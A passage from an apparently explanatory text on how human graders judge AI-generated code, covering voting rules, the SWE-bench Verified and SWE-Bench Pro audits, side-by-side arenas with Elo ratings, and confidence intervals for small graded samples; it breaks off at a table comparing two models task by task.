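Evaluators can also settle disagreements with a fixed voting rule. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists majority voting among the most common methods and calls it "often a strong baseline" for statistical methods that weight graders by their estimated expertise. Some projects require more than a simple majority, or even unanimity. Two graders who disagree have no majority, so evaluators have to discard the item or find another grader.

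Each voting rule trades one kind of error for another. Suppose three graders look for flawed items, and an item they flag is rejected. Each grader wrongly flags 10% of sound items and misses 30% of flawed ones, independently of the others.

| An item is rejected if | Sound items rejected | Flawed items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one grader flags it (strictest) | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| At least two flag it (majority) | 2.8% | 21.6% |
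| All three flag it (most lenient) | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Under the strictest rule, a sound item is kept only if none of the three graders rejects it. If each grader independently rejects 10% of sound items, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so about 27% of sound items are rejected. With five such graders, 41% would be. A pass rate under this rule therefore tends to fall as a study adds graders, even if the programs stay the same.

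The strictest rule makes sense when accepting a flawed item does more harm than losing a sound one. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) first applied such a rule when two authors checked 100 outputs of an automated judge, marking an output as true only if both accepted it. The two then discussed their disagreements, which let them restore outputs that one of them had wrongly rejected.

Under the most lenient rule, a page passes if any grader passes it, so the least careful grader can decide the result. If one grader forgets to test a bill-splitting page with zero people, the page can pass even though everyone else saw it display "Infinity". This rule is reasonable only when false alarms are a bigger problem than missed bugs, for example if pages sometimes fail to load because of a grader's own computer.

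A majority vote gives the wrong label when most graders miss the same bug. Two people who try the common-elements function only on short lists of small numbers would outvote a third who entered [6, 8, 1] and saw the wrong order, even though the third has proof that the function is broken. On questions of correctness, a reproducible failure on an input the request covers should decide the label, no matter how many graders passed the program. Voting is better suited to questions of judgment, such as whether code is readable.

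### Keeping the split

Evaluators can also leave disagreements unresolved and report them. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two doctoral researchers judged whether 300 test inputs were valid under the written problem description. They agreed that 275 were invalid and 18 were valid, and disagreed on the other seven. The paper reports the share both called valid and the share both called invalid, without resolving the seven. The valid share of the sample is therefore between 6.0% and 8.3%, depending on how the seven are counted.

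The paper also set aside 67 inputs for follow-up review, including every disagreement, every input that both reviewers had called valid, and some other agreed cases as a quality control.

Keeping the split is the most accurate choice when the request is ambiguous, as with the sphere of negative radius, because forcing a single label would hide the ambiguity. But some splits are oversights that a few minutes of checking would have resolved.

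These methods can be combined. Suppose two graders disagree on six of 50 bill-splitting pages. They could first rerun the inputs that led to each fail, which might settle four of the disagreements. A third grader who hasn't seen the verdicts could then judge the remaining two pages, mixed in with some undisputed ones. The report would give the final pass rate, along with the rates under the strictest and most lenient rules.

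### SWE-bench Verified and the most severe label

The screening of SWE-bench is this field's best-documented use of the strictest rule. The results show how the rule affects a large set of human judgments, but not how well people agree about AI-generated code, because the graders judged tasks and their tests rather than generated programs.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task should be discarded.

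In one type of rejected task, the scikit-learn library had a setting that users could change but the code ignored. The tests required a deprecation warning for the setting in exact words that the task description didn't contain, so a model would have had almost no chance of producing them.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, so a single developer could remove a task. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had inadequate descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major problems. It then chose 500 of the rest, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour. It acknowledged that the rule would discard too many tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in the ones that remained.

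After the screening, GPT-4o's score with the best-performing supporting software rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set. The Verified tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reused the developers' individual labels, and its counts make it possible to compare the strictest rule with the most lenient one.

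| Problem | At least one of three developers flagged it | All three flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate description | 38.3% | about 3.6% |
| Unfair tests | 61.1% | about 18.9% |

The developers disagreed about the descriptions of more than a third of the tasks and about the tests of more than 40%. For those tasks, the choice of rule for settling disagreements could determine the outcome.

OpenAI published no agreement coefficient with these results, but the counts limit its possible values. If scores of 0 and 1 are treated as acceptable and 2 and 3 as severe, pairs of developers agreed about 77% of the time on descriptions and 72% of the time on test sets. Fleiss' kappa must then be between about 0.10 and 0.41 for descriptions, and between 0.36 and 0.43 for tests. The exact values depend on how many of the tasks with split verdicts had one severe rating and how many had two, which anyone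 can work out from the public labels.

With agreement this low, the strictest rule probably discarded many sound tasks. The labels alone are not enough to tell how many, because a lone developer who flagged a task may have noticed a real problem that the others missed.

### The flaws that remained

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

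One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another task's description covers one problem with a SymPy function, but its tests also check fixes for two others.

The rule would have removed either task if any developer had given it a severe label in 2024, so none did. Even the strictest rule can't remove a flawed task if every grader overlooks the flaw or considers it minor. The screening could therefore discard many sound tasks and still keep dozens of flawed ones.

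The audit's procedure was a sensible compromise, because one engineer's concern sent a task to a second team for review instead of leading to an automatic rejection. The second review matters a great deal when so many engineers can flag a task. If six engineers each wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of one another, 47% of sound tasks would get at least one flag. OpenAI doesn't report how many flags the second team overturned.

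The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 audited tasks. Choosing tasks that a model often failed also selects for flawed tests, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a task hard to solve. The 82 flawed tasks put the flaw rate for the full 500-task benchmark at 16.4% or higher, since some of the 362 unaudited tasks could be flawed even though o3 solved them. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of a later release of the software.

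Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark by asking two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether each task's tests could reject a reasonable correct solution. A task counted as flawed only if both models flagged it, the opposite of the 2024 rule. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. They both flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best published systems had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems had solved. An audit of only the hardest tasks would therefore give a far higher rate than an audit of all 500.

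Aggarwal and Hu also tested their rule on 206 tasks that had been classed as flawed or sound on earlier evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% of the flawed tasks but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones. Requiring both models to agree lowered these figures to 89% and 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 alone matched the pair on both figures, so the second vote improved only on GPT-6.1 Sol. The pair also flagged 65 of the 67 tasks whose tests all three developers had called unfair in 2024, which suggests that the developers were mostly right when they all flagged a task. The result doesn't show how often a developer was right when the other two disagreed.

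### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. The engineers escalated disagreements and uncertain cases.

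The engineers called 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while the agent pipeline called 200 broken (27.4%). Both figures exclude any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag. The engineers may also have been too quick to call tasks broken, since they saw only suspicious ones and judged 87% of them broken. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in any tasks believed to be sound, which would have shown how often the engineers called sound tasks broken.

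The engineers formed a view before they could consult the automated analysis, so it could not influence their initial judgments, but it could influence the labels they assigned afterward. Publishing both the initial and final judgments would show how often the analysis changed someone's mind.

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the pipeline's categories, such as "overly strict tests", in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement between the engineers and the pipeline, not among the five engineers. The engineers could choose several categories for one task, and did so more often than the pipeline, which makes overlap by chance more likely. OpenAI doesn't report an agreement coefficient for the engineers, or how often they disagreed, in either of its 2026 audits.

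## Comparing two programs side by side

Graders who compare two programs side by side don't have to decide how good a program must be to count as acceptable. Evaluators mostly use these comparisons to rank models, and two public platforms have collected thousands of them for AI-generated code.

### How a comparison works

The evaluator gives one task to two models and shows the grader both programs without naming the models. The evaluator randomly chooses which program goes on the left, since people may favor one position, and records the position along with the vote. Both programs appear at the same time because graders could otherwise settle on the one they saw first or reward a model for being fast. The grader then runs both programs and chooses one of four answers: the left is better, the right is better, they are tied, or both are bad.

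Removing a model's name doesn't always hide its identity. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models and human experts. The team removed model names from the file names, but some models were still recognizable by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

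### What a win leaves out

A program can win a side-by-side comparison and still be unusable. A page that splits a $10.00 bill among three people as $3.33 each is better than one that shows "NaN", but it still fails the bill-splitting rule because the shares add up to only $9.99.

A losing program can also be usable. In GDPval, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the work bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's version better. Counting every loss as a failure would greatly overstate how often GPT-5's work was unfit for use.

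A model can even win more comparisons while producing fewer acceptable programs. Imagine 100 tasks with these results:

| Tasks | Model A's program | Model B's program | Graders prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Acceptable, polished | Acceptable, plain | Model A |
| 15 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Model B |
| 10 | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Model B |
| 30 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Neither |

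Model A wins 45 comparisons to 25, but its pass rate is 60% and Model B's is 70%.

Comparisons show differences that a pass rate misses. If two models both pass 95% of tasks, pass-or-fail grading can hardly separate them, but graders may still prefer one model's programs most of the time. Evaluators who need both kinds of information can ask graders to mark each program as pass or fail and choose the one they prefer. This takes little extra time once the grader has run both programs.

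### BigCodeArena: running both programs before voting

Two programs can look equally good as code but behave very differently. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each built a photo gallery as a web page. The source code of both looked reasonable, but only one page displayed an attractive, working grid of pictures.

BigCodeArena is a public website that runs the programs being compared. A user enters a request, tries out the programs that two models produce, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". Users can click through the pages, play the games and edit the code before they vote. The site shows neither program until both have finished running, and it reveals the models' names only after the vote.

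The site collected 14,123 conversations in five months. The ranking used only conversations with at least two exchanges and executed code, which left 4,731 votes on ten models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, but the ranking is out of date because it covers the models available in February 2025.

To check the votes, two experts with more than five years of programming experience judged 470 randomly chosen sessions again, without knowing how the original users had voted. They had to run all the code and had ten minutes for each comparison.

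| Who is compared | Same choice | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original voters and one expert | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Original voters and the other expert | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The original voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, so there is no sign that the voters were less reliable. This is somewhat surprising, because 72% of the 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program lasted 30 seconds or less.

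However, Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to vote alongside the anonymous visitors. They told the volunteers to hold conversations of at least two exchanges, which the ranking also required. The volunteers may therefore have cast a good part of the 4,731 votes, and a site without such volunteers could get worse votes.

In all three rows of the table, the agreement rate and the kappa imply chance agreement of about 50%. Two equally common answers would give that rate, while four would give 25%, so either people rarely chose "tie" or "both bad", or the calculation left those votes out. The figures are therefore good evidence that people agree on which program is better, but weak evidence that they agree on when both are bad.

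Most of the remaining disagreements arose where both programs ran but differed in how they handled input, errors or the user's clicks. One grader may submit an empty form and see a crash that another grader never triggers. Giving graders a short list of things to try, like the three bills in the bill-splitting rule, would probably resolve some of these disagreements.

The experts in GDPval agreed less often, 71% of the time, although they spent more than an hour on the average comparison. The 71% covers all 44 occupations, so it isn't an estimate for software alone.

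### Copilot Arena and the top suggestion

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers while they worked. Its tool runs inside the code editor Visual Studio Code and shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top suggestion and Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and each insertion counts as a vote. A developer who wants neither keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

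These developers were choosing code for their own projects, which gave them a reason to choose well. But they couldn't run a suggestion before accepting it, and the median vote took seven seconds.

The tool put the two suggestions in random order, yet users chose the top one 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues doubt that this was just a reflex, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion (and nine to accept the bottom one). Six seconds is long enough to read one short suggestion and decide it is good enough, without comparing it with the other.

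Random order keeps this habit from favoring any one model, but the habit still makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose 72% of users always take the top suggestion and the other 28% choose purely on merit. The top suggestion then wins 72% + 14% = 86% of the time, as in Copilot Arena. Suppose also that the users who choose on merit prefer Model A to Model B two-thirds of the time. Model A gets half of the automatic votes and two-thirds of the rest, so it wins only 36% + 18.7% = 54.7% overall.

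*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* deals with this problem by using only those Copilot Arena votes in which the user accepted the second (bottom) suggestion, on the grounds that users may accept the first without properly looking at the other. In the invented example, this filter works perfectly. Everyone who accepts a bottom suggestion has compared the two, and Model A wins two-thirds of those votes.

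The filter discards roughly six votes in seven, and the users who remain may have unusual tastes or patience. It also always puts the preferred suggestion at the bottom, so anyone who reuses the data has to reshuffle the order. Otherwise, a grader who always picked the bottom suggestion would score 100%.

The same study had its own annotators judge 30 code completions, 30 chat answers and 30 code edits. The annotators' majority choice matched the original user's on 25 completions, 21 chat answers and 20 edits. Agreement may be highest for completions because the filter had removed hasty votes, but with 30 examples of each kind, the differences could easily be due to chance.

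### Is disagreement an error or a matter of taste?

A grader who prefers a program that crashes to one that works has made a mistake, but when both programs work and graders disagree, it is less clear that any of them is wrong. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied this situation with 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect: how many comments they have, how much they are split into functions, how much computation they need, or how readable they are.

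The study hired 73 experts with a background in software engineering, and three of them judged each pair of programs. They used a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one program (0) to a strong preference for the other (5). The scale has no midpoint because people tend to choose a neutral answer when they can. However, this means someone with no preference has to pick a side, so some of the 2s and 3s are probably ties.

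Mokhova and colleagues report no agreement coefficient because they don't think these questions have a right answer for experts to agree on. They do report the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair.

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 points |
| Division into functions | 1.81 points |
| Computation needed | 1.67 points |
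| Readability | 1.49 points |
| All pairs | 1.74 points |

If experts picked ratings at random, using all six equally often, the gap would average 1.94 points. The experts were only slightly closer than that overall, and on comments they were no closer. This benchmark is rough because the ratings weren't spread evenly over the scale, but one expert's rating is clearly a poor guide to another's.

Much of this disagreement looks like a real difference in taste. One pair contained two versions of a Fibonacci program, one with few comments and the other with a comment on nearly every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one. They are unlikely to have missed the difference, because the instructions told them which version had more comments and they had all passed a test that required them to identify such differences in eight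 pairs without a mistake.

Careless clicking would also produce large gaps, and the average gap can't distinguish it from taste. The experts' other ratings could, since each expert judged about 90 pairs or more. An expert who dislikes comments should prefer the sparse version in most of the pairs that differ in their comments, while a careless expert's choices would show no such pattern. Asking experts to rate a few pairs twice would also help.

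Some disagreements about computation arose instead because experts assumed things that the problem didn't state. One expert may care about a program's speed in the worst case and another about its speed on typical input. They could agree completely once the evaluator tells them which matters. When a disagreement is about taste, evaluators can report the split, such as "60% preferred fewer comments".

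### Is 20 wins out of 30 enough?

Suppose graders compare two models on a set of tasks. Model A wins 20 comparisons, Model B wins 10, and the rest are ties. The *sign test* calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if graders had no overall preference.

If graders had no preference, each decided comparison would be like a coin toss. The chance of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses is 4.9%. The two-sided test also counts results at least as lopsided in favor of Model B, which doubles the chance to 9.9%. This is the *p-value*, about 0.10. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant, so 20 wins out of 30 isn't enough.

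Winning 20 out of 30 comparisons is not statistically significant, but winning 21 would be, with a p-value of 0.04. One extra win shouldn't turn "no difference" into "a difference", so it is more useful to look at the range of plausible win rates. For 20 out of 30, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 81%, which means Model A could be far better than Model B or no better at all.

Annotators matched the original user on 20 of 30 code edits. By the same arithmetic, that result alone doesn't rule out that they matched no more often than coin tosses would.

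A slighter preference takes more comparisons to detect. If graders really prefer Model A two-thirds of the time, about 70 decided comparisons give an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 800 for the same chance.

### Bradley–Terry ratings and Elo points

The sign test handles two models. Ranking ten of them requires a way to combine the results of 45 different pairings, and both platforms use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength. If Model A has strength a and Model B has strength b, then

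P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If models A and B have strengths a and b, the odds that A wins are e^(a − b), so equal strengths give a probability of 50%. Because only the difference between strengths matters, evaluators can fix one model's strength at any value and measure the rest from there. Chi and colleagues set Mistral's Codestral to 0. A computer then finds the other strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

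Leaderboards often convert the strengths to *Elo points*, a scale that comes from chess:

difference in Elo points = 400 × log10(odds of winning)

A model that wins two-thirds of the time has odds of 2 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, and 400 × 0.301 is about 120 points.

| Win probability | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 66.7% | 120 |
| 75% | 191 |
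| 90% | 382 |

An Elo difference looks precise even when it is based on little data. For 20 wins out of 30 comparisons, the difference is 120 points, but the confidence interval runs from about −10 to 250.

The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, the odds multiply to 4 to 1, so A should beat C 80% of the time, a rating difference of 241 points. This works only if one number per model is enough to describe people's preferences, which wasn't quite true in Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues found that 28 of 90 possible win rates differed substantially between votes on web-application code and votes on algorithm problems, while only six did between Python and other languages. A single rating therefore depends on the mix of tasks that users brought.

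The strongest and weakest models in Copilot Arena had strengths of 0.07 and −0.15, a gap of 38 Elo points, which gives the strongest only a 55% chance of beating the weakest. The models may have been that close, or users' habit of taking the top suggestion could have hidden a larger difference. An extra term in the statistical model can represent the advantage of the top position, but Chi and colleagues left it out and relied on the random order of the suggestions.

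Users tended to prefer longer suggestions, but adding terms to the analysis for the length of each suggestion and the time it took to arrive hardly changed the ranking.

Their ranking had almost no relation to the models' test scores. Its rank correlation with three test-based benchmarks was between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. Its correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, was 0.62. These figures are imprecise because they cover at most ten models, but a high place in a preference ranking can't substitute for a high pass rate.

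### Ties and "both bad"

The sign test leaves out comparisons without a winner. Ratings and win rates can include them, and whether they do affects the result. Suppose the 30 decided comparisons came from a set of 50, in which graders also called 12 pairs tied and 8 pairs both bad.

| Treatment of the 20 undecided pairs | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 of 30 (67%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
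| Half a win for each model | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Ties are successes, "both bad" is a failure | 32 of 50 (64%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| All are successes | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Leaving ties out shows which model graders prefer when they have a preference, and the developer-and-LLM bias study did this. Counting a tie as half a win for each model brings the ratings closer together, in this case from 120 Elo points apart to 70. BigCodeArena's ranking counts ties as half-wins and treats "tie" and "both bad" alike, so two excellent programs affect the ratings in the same way as two useless ones. Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model with a separate term for how often ties occur.

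GDPval's main result counts a tie as a success for the AI model, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does the same, but with a language model as the judge. This makes sense for testing whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, but a score of 50% then doesn't mean the two sides are equal. In the last row of the table, for example, both models score above 50%. The best model in GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so the human professional won outright in the other 52.4%. If there were any ties, the model's share of outright wins was below 47.6%.

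Copilot Arena had no button for a tie or for "both bad". Developers who liked neither suggestion kept typing, which didn't count as a vote. The tool served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, so its ranking is based only on the rare cases in which a developer chose one of the two.

It is best to publish all four counts. In the example, graders found both programs bad on 8 of 50 tasks, which neither a win rate nor an Elo rating would show.

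### People who vote more than once

The sign test and the usual confidence intervals treat every vote as independent. But votes from the same person tend to be alike, because someone who likes heavily commented code will keep voting for it. If one grader casts 20 of 30 votes, the result may mostly reflect that grader's taste.

Copilot Arena's users cast about seven votes each on average. The team calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling individual votes and recalculating the ranking, a method that ignores which user cast each vote. As a rough correction, if each user cast seven votes with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 11,604 votes would be equivalent to about 7,250 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 26% wider. The effect is larger if a few users cast most of the votes.

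The remedy is to resample whole users with all their votes, just as resampling whole projects accounts for related test cases. This is possible with Copilot Arena's data because Copilot Arena recorded an ID for each user. A platform can also limit how many votes from one person count toward the ranking, but this discards some data.

Votes on the same task are also correlated. In GDPval, each model produced three outputs per task and three experts graded each output, which gives nine comparisons per task. If a task suits the model, all nine will tend to favor it. The 220 tasks therefore yield 1,980 comparisons per model, but far less information than 1,980 separate tasks would. In a small study, it is usually better to collect one vote on each of 30 tasks than ten votes on each of three.

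## What a small graded sample says about a pass rate

Side-by-side comparisons can't give a pass rate, so evaluators who need one have to collect pass-or-fail verdicts. Grading by hand is slow, and many studies collect only a few dozen verdicts. If we assume for now that every verdict is correct, only sampling error remains.

### The Wilson interval

A grader checks 20 programs chosen at random from a model's output, and 14 are acceptable. The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range for the true pass rate. If x of n programs pass, p is x/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

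center = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √n × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / (n + z²)

For 14 passes out of 20, the center is 15.92/23.84 = 0.668 and the half-width is 0.187, so the interval runs from 48% to 85%. This result could come from a model that fails half the time or from one that fails one time in six.

| Programs that pass | Wilson interval | Textbook interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 50% to 90% |
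| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | 61% to 79% |
| 350 of 500 | 66% to 74% | 66% to 74% |

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the sample. If the true rate were 48%, pass rates in samples of 20 would have a standard error of 11 points, and a result of 70% would be about two standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 85%, the standard error would be 8 points, and 70% would be about two standard errors below it. The interval therefore extends further below 70% than above it.

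Grading 500 programs instead of 20 takes 25 times as much work but narrows the interval only to about a fifth of its width.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Most textbooks teach a simpler formula:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula calculates the standard error from the sample's own pass rate, as if that were the true rate. This makes little difference when the sample is large and the rate is moderate, as the last row of the table shows, but the formula works poorly when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If 19 of 20 programs pass, the textbook interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. If all 20 pass, it runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the model never fails. The Wilson intervals for the same results are 76% to 99% and 84% to 100%.

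Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% confidence interval contains the true rate. With a true rate of 50% and 40 observations, it does so only 91.9% of the time, even though this case easily meets the usual condition of at least five or ten expected results of each kind. A larger sample doesn't always help. If 0.5% of programs are bad, the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 programs but only 79.2% with 592.

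The last drop comes from samples with exactly one bad program. In a sample of 591, the interval for the failure rate then ends just above the true rate of 0.5%. In a sample of 592, it ends just below 0.5% and misses the true rate. About 15% of samples have exactly one bad program, so adding one program to the sample makes the interval contain the true rate about 15 percentage points less often.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the same formula in simulated evaluations of language models, with true pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Resampling the results also did badly. If all 20 programs pass, every resample contains only passes, so the interval again has no width.

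Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that gives similar results. For samples of more than 40, Brown and colleagues suggest an interval that is easy to calculate by hand, which adds two passes and two fails to the results and then applies the textbook formula. For 14 of 20, the calculation uses 16 of 24 and gives 48% to 86%. There is little reason to use the textbook formula without this adjustment, because software can calculate a Wilson interval just as quickly.

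### When no program passes

If none of the programs in a sample is acceptable, the model may still produce acceptable ones occasionally. With a true pass rate of p, the chance that n randomly chosen programs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, extends up to the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Sample with no acceptable program | Highest pass rate in the exact 95% interval |
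|---|---|
| 15 programs | 21.8% |
| 18 programs | 18.5% |
| 50 programs | 7.1% |
| 100 programs | 3.6% |
| 500 programs | 0.7% |

The same limits apply in reverse when every program passes. A model that passes 15 out of 15 could still fail 21.8% of the time.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two open-source projects. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed one attempt per issue by hand for 15 of the issues and skipped the other three for lack of time. It found that none of the 15 attempts could be merged without substantial extra work, so the true pass rate could be as high as 21.8%. If METR had reviewed all 18 and rejected them all, the limit would have been 18.5%.

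METR's original chart showed an interval from 0% to 0% for this result, which is what the textbook formula gives. METR replaced the chart the next day and acknowledged the mistake.

The interval's formula uses only the number of passes, so it leaves out what the reviewers found in each attempt. METR checked for five kinds of problem, such as missing documentation or inadequate tests, and every attempt had at least three. Even the four that passed the project's own tests would have taken an estimated average of 26 minutes to fix. If several attempts had been near misses, a true rate of 15% or 20% would be easier to believe.

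Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for general use because it is usually wider than necessary. The choice of interval hardly matters when the count is zero. The Wilson interval for 0 of 15 ends at 20.4%.

### More verdicts on the same programs or tasks

If two graders both judge the 20 programs, they produce 40 verdicts, but the sample is still 20 programs. When both graders are always right, the second set of verdicts is a copy of the first. Treating 28 passes in 40 verdicts as 28 passes in 40 programs would give an interval of 55% to 82%, which is too narrow.

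Having the model attempt each task several times adds some information, but less than it seems to. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical run. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts would all have succeeded on 0.5% of tasks and all failed on 12%. The actual figures were 15.5% and 47.1%, so on most tasks the next four attempts had the same result as the first.

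The *within-task correlation* measures how alike the attempts at one task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m attempts per task, the number of independent programs that would give the same precision is

effective sample = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

Suppose a model attempts each of 20 tasks five times, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 attempts give as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent programs. If 70 of the 100 attempts pass, the interval for the pass rate is about 53% to 83%, compared with 60% to 78% for 100 separate tasks. Ten attempts per task would be equivalent to about 36 independent programs, and adding more attempts could never raise that number above 40.

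A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for code. If each of the agent's results had been unrelated to the task, its score would have varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 1.5 points. Because every run used the same tasks, this variation reflects only the agent's inconsistency. It accounts for (1.5/2.1)², or about half, of the variance, and differences between tasks account for the other half, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation gives correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 for most of the study's other settings, though a standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents answering questions that required reasoning and tools.

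An evaluator who can afford 100 verdicts should therefore grade one attempt at each of 100 tasks if there are that many. Mustahsan and colleagues show why by splitting the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks) / tasks + (variance within tasks) / (tasks × attempts per task)

With a fixed budget, the second part stays the same however the evaluator divides the verdicts, so the evaluator can reduce only the first part, and only by including more tasks.

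The 200 bill-splitting pages are an extreme case because they are all attempts at one task. Grading them all would show very precisely how well the model handles that task, but almost nothing about how well it builds web pages in general.

### Tasks from the same project

Different tasks can also resemble each other. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 projects, and an agent that does well on one Django issue will tend to do well on others. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used the published results of 129 systems to measure how this affects scores. If an evaluator picks 40 tasks at random, a system's score has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Picking two projects and taking 20 tasks from each raises the standard deviation to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks estimate the score only about as precisely as 26 random ones.

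The correlation within a project is small, typically between 0.03 and 0.04. It has a noticeable effect because the formula multiplies it by the number of other tasks from the same project, in this case 19.

Resampling whole projects is the usual way to allow for such similarities, but it needs a fair number of projects. In Qiu's tests with eight projects of five tasks each, 95% intervals from resampling contained the system's score on the full benchmark 91% of the time. With two projects, they did so 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu also tried estimating the correlation from other systems' earlier results on the same benchmark and widening the ordinary interval to match. These intervals contained the full-benchmark score 94% to 95% of the time.

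METR's sample has this weakness too. Fifteen of its 18 issues came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and the other three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The 21.8% limit was calculated as if the graded attempts were independent, so it may be too low for a claim about open-source projects in general.

### Two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators should compare their results task by task. Suppose graders judge one program from each model on 50 tasks:

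| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 28 | 10 |
| Model A fails | 5 | 7 |

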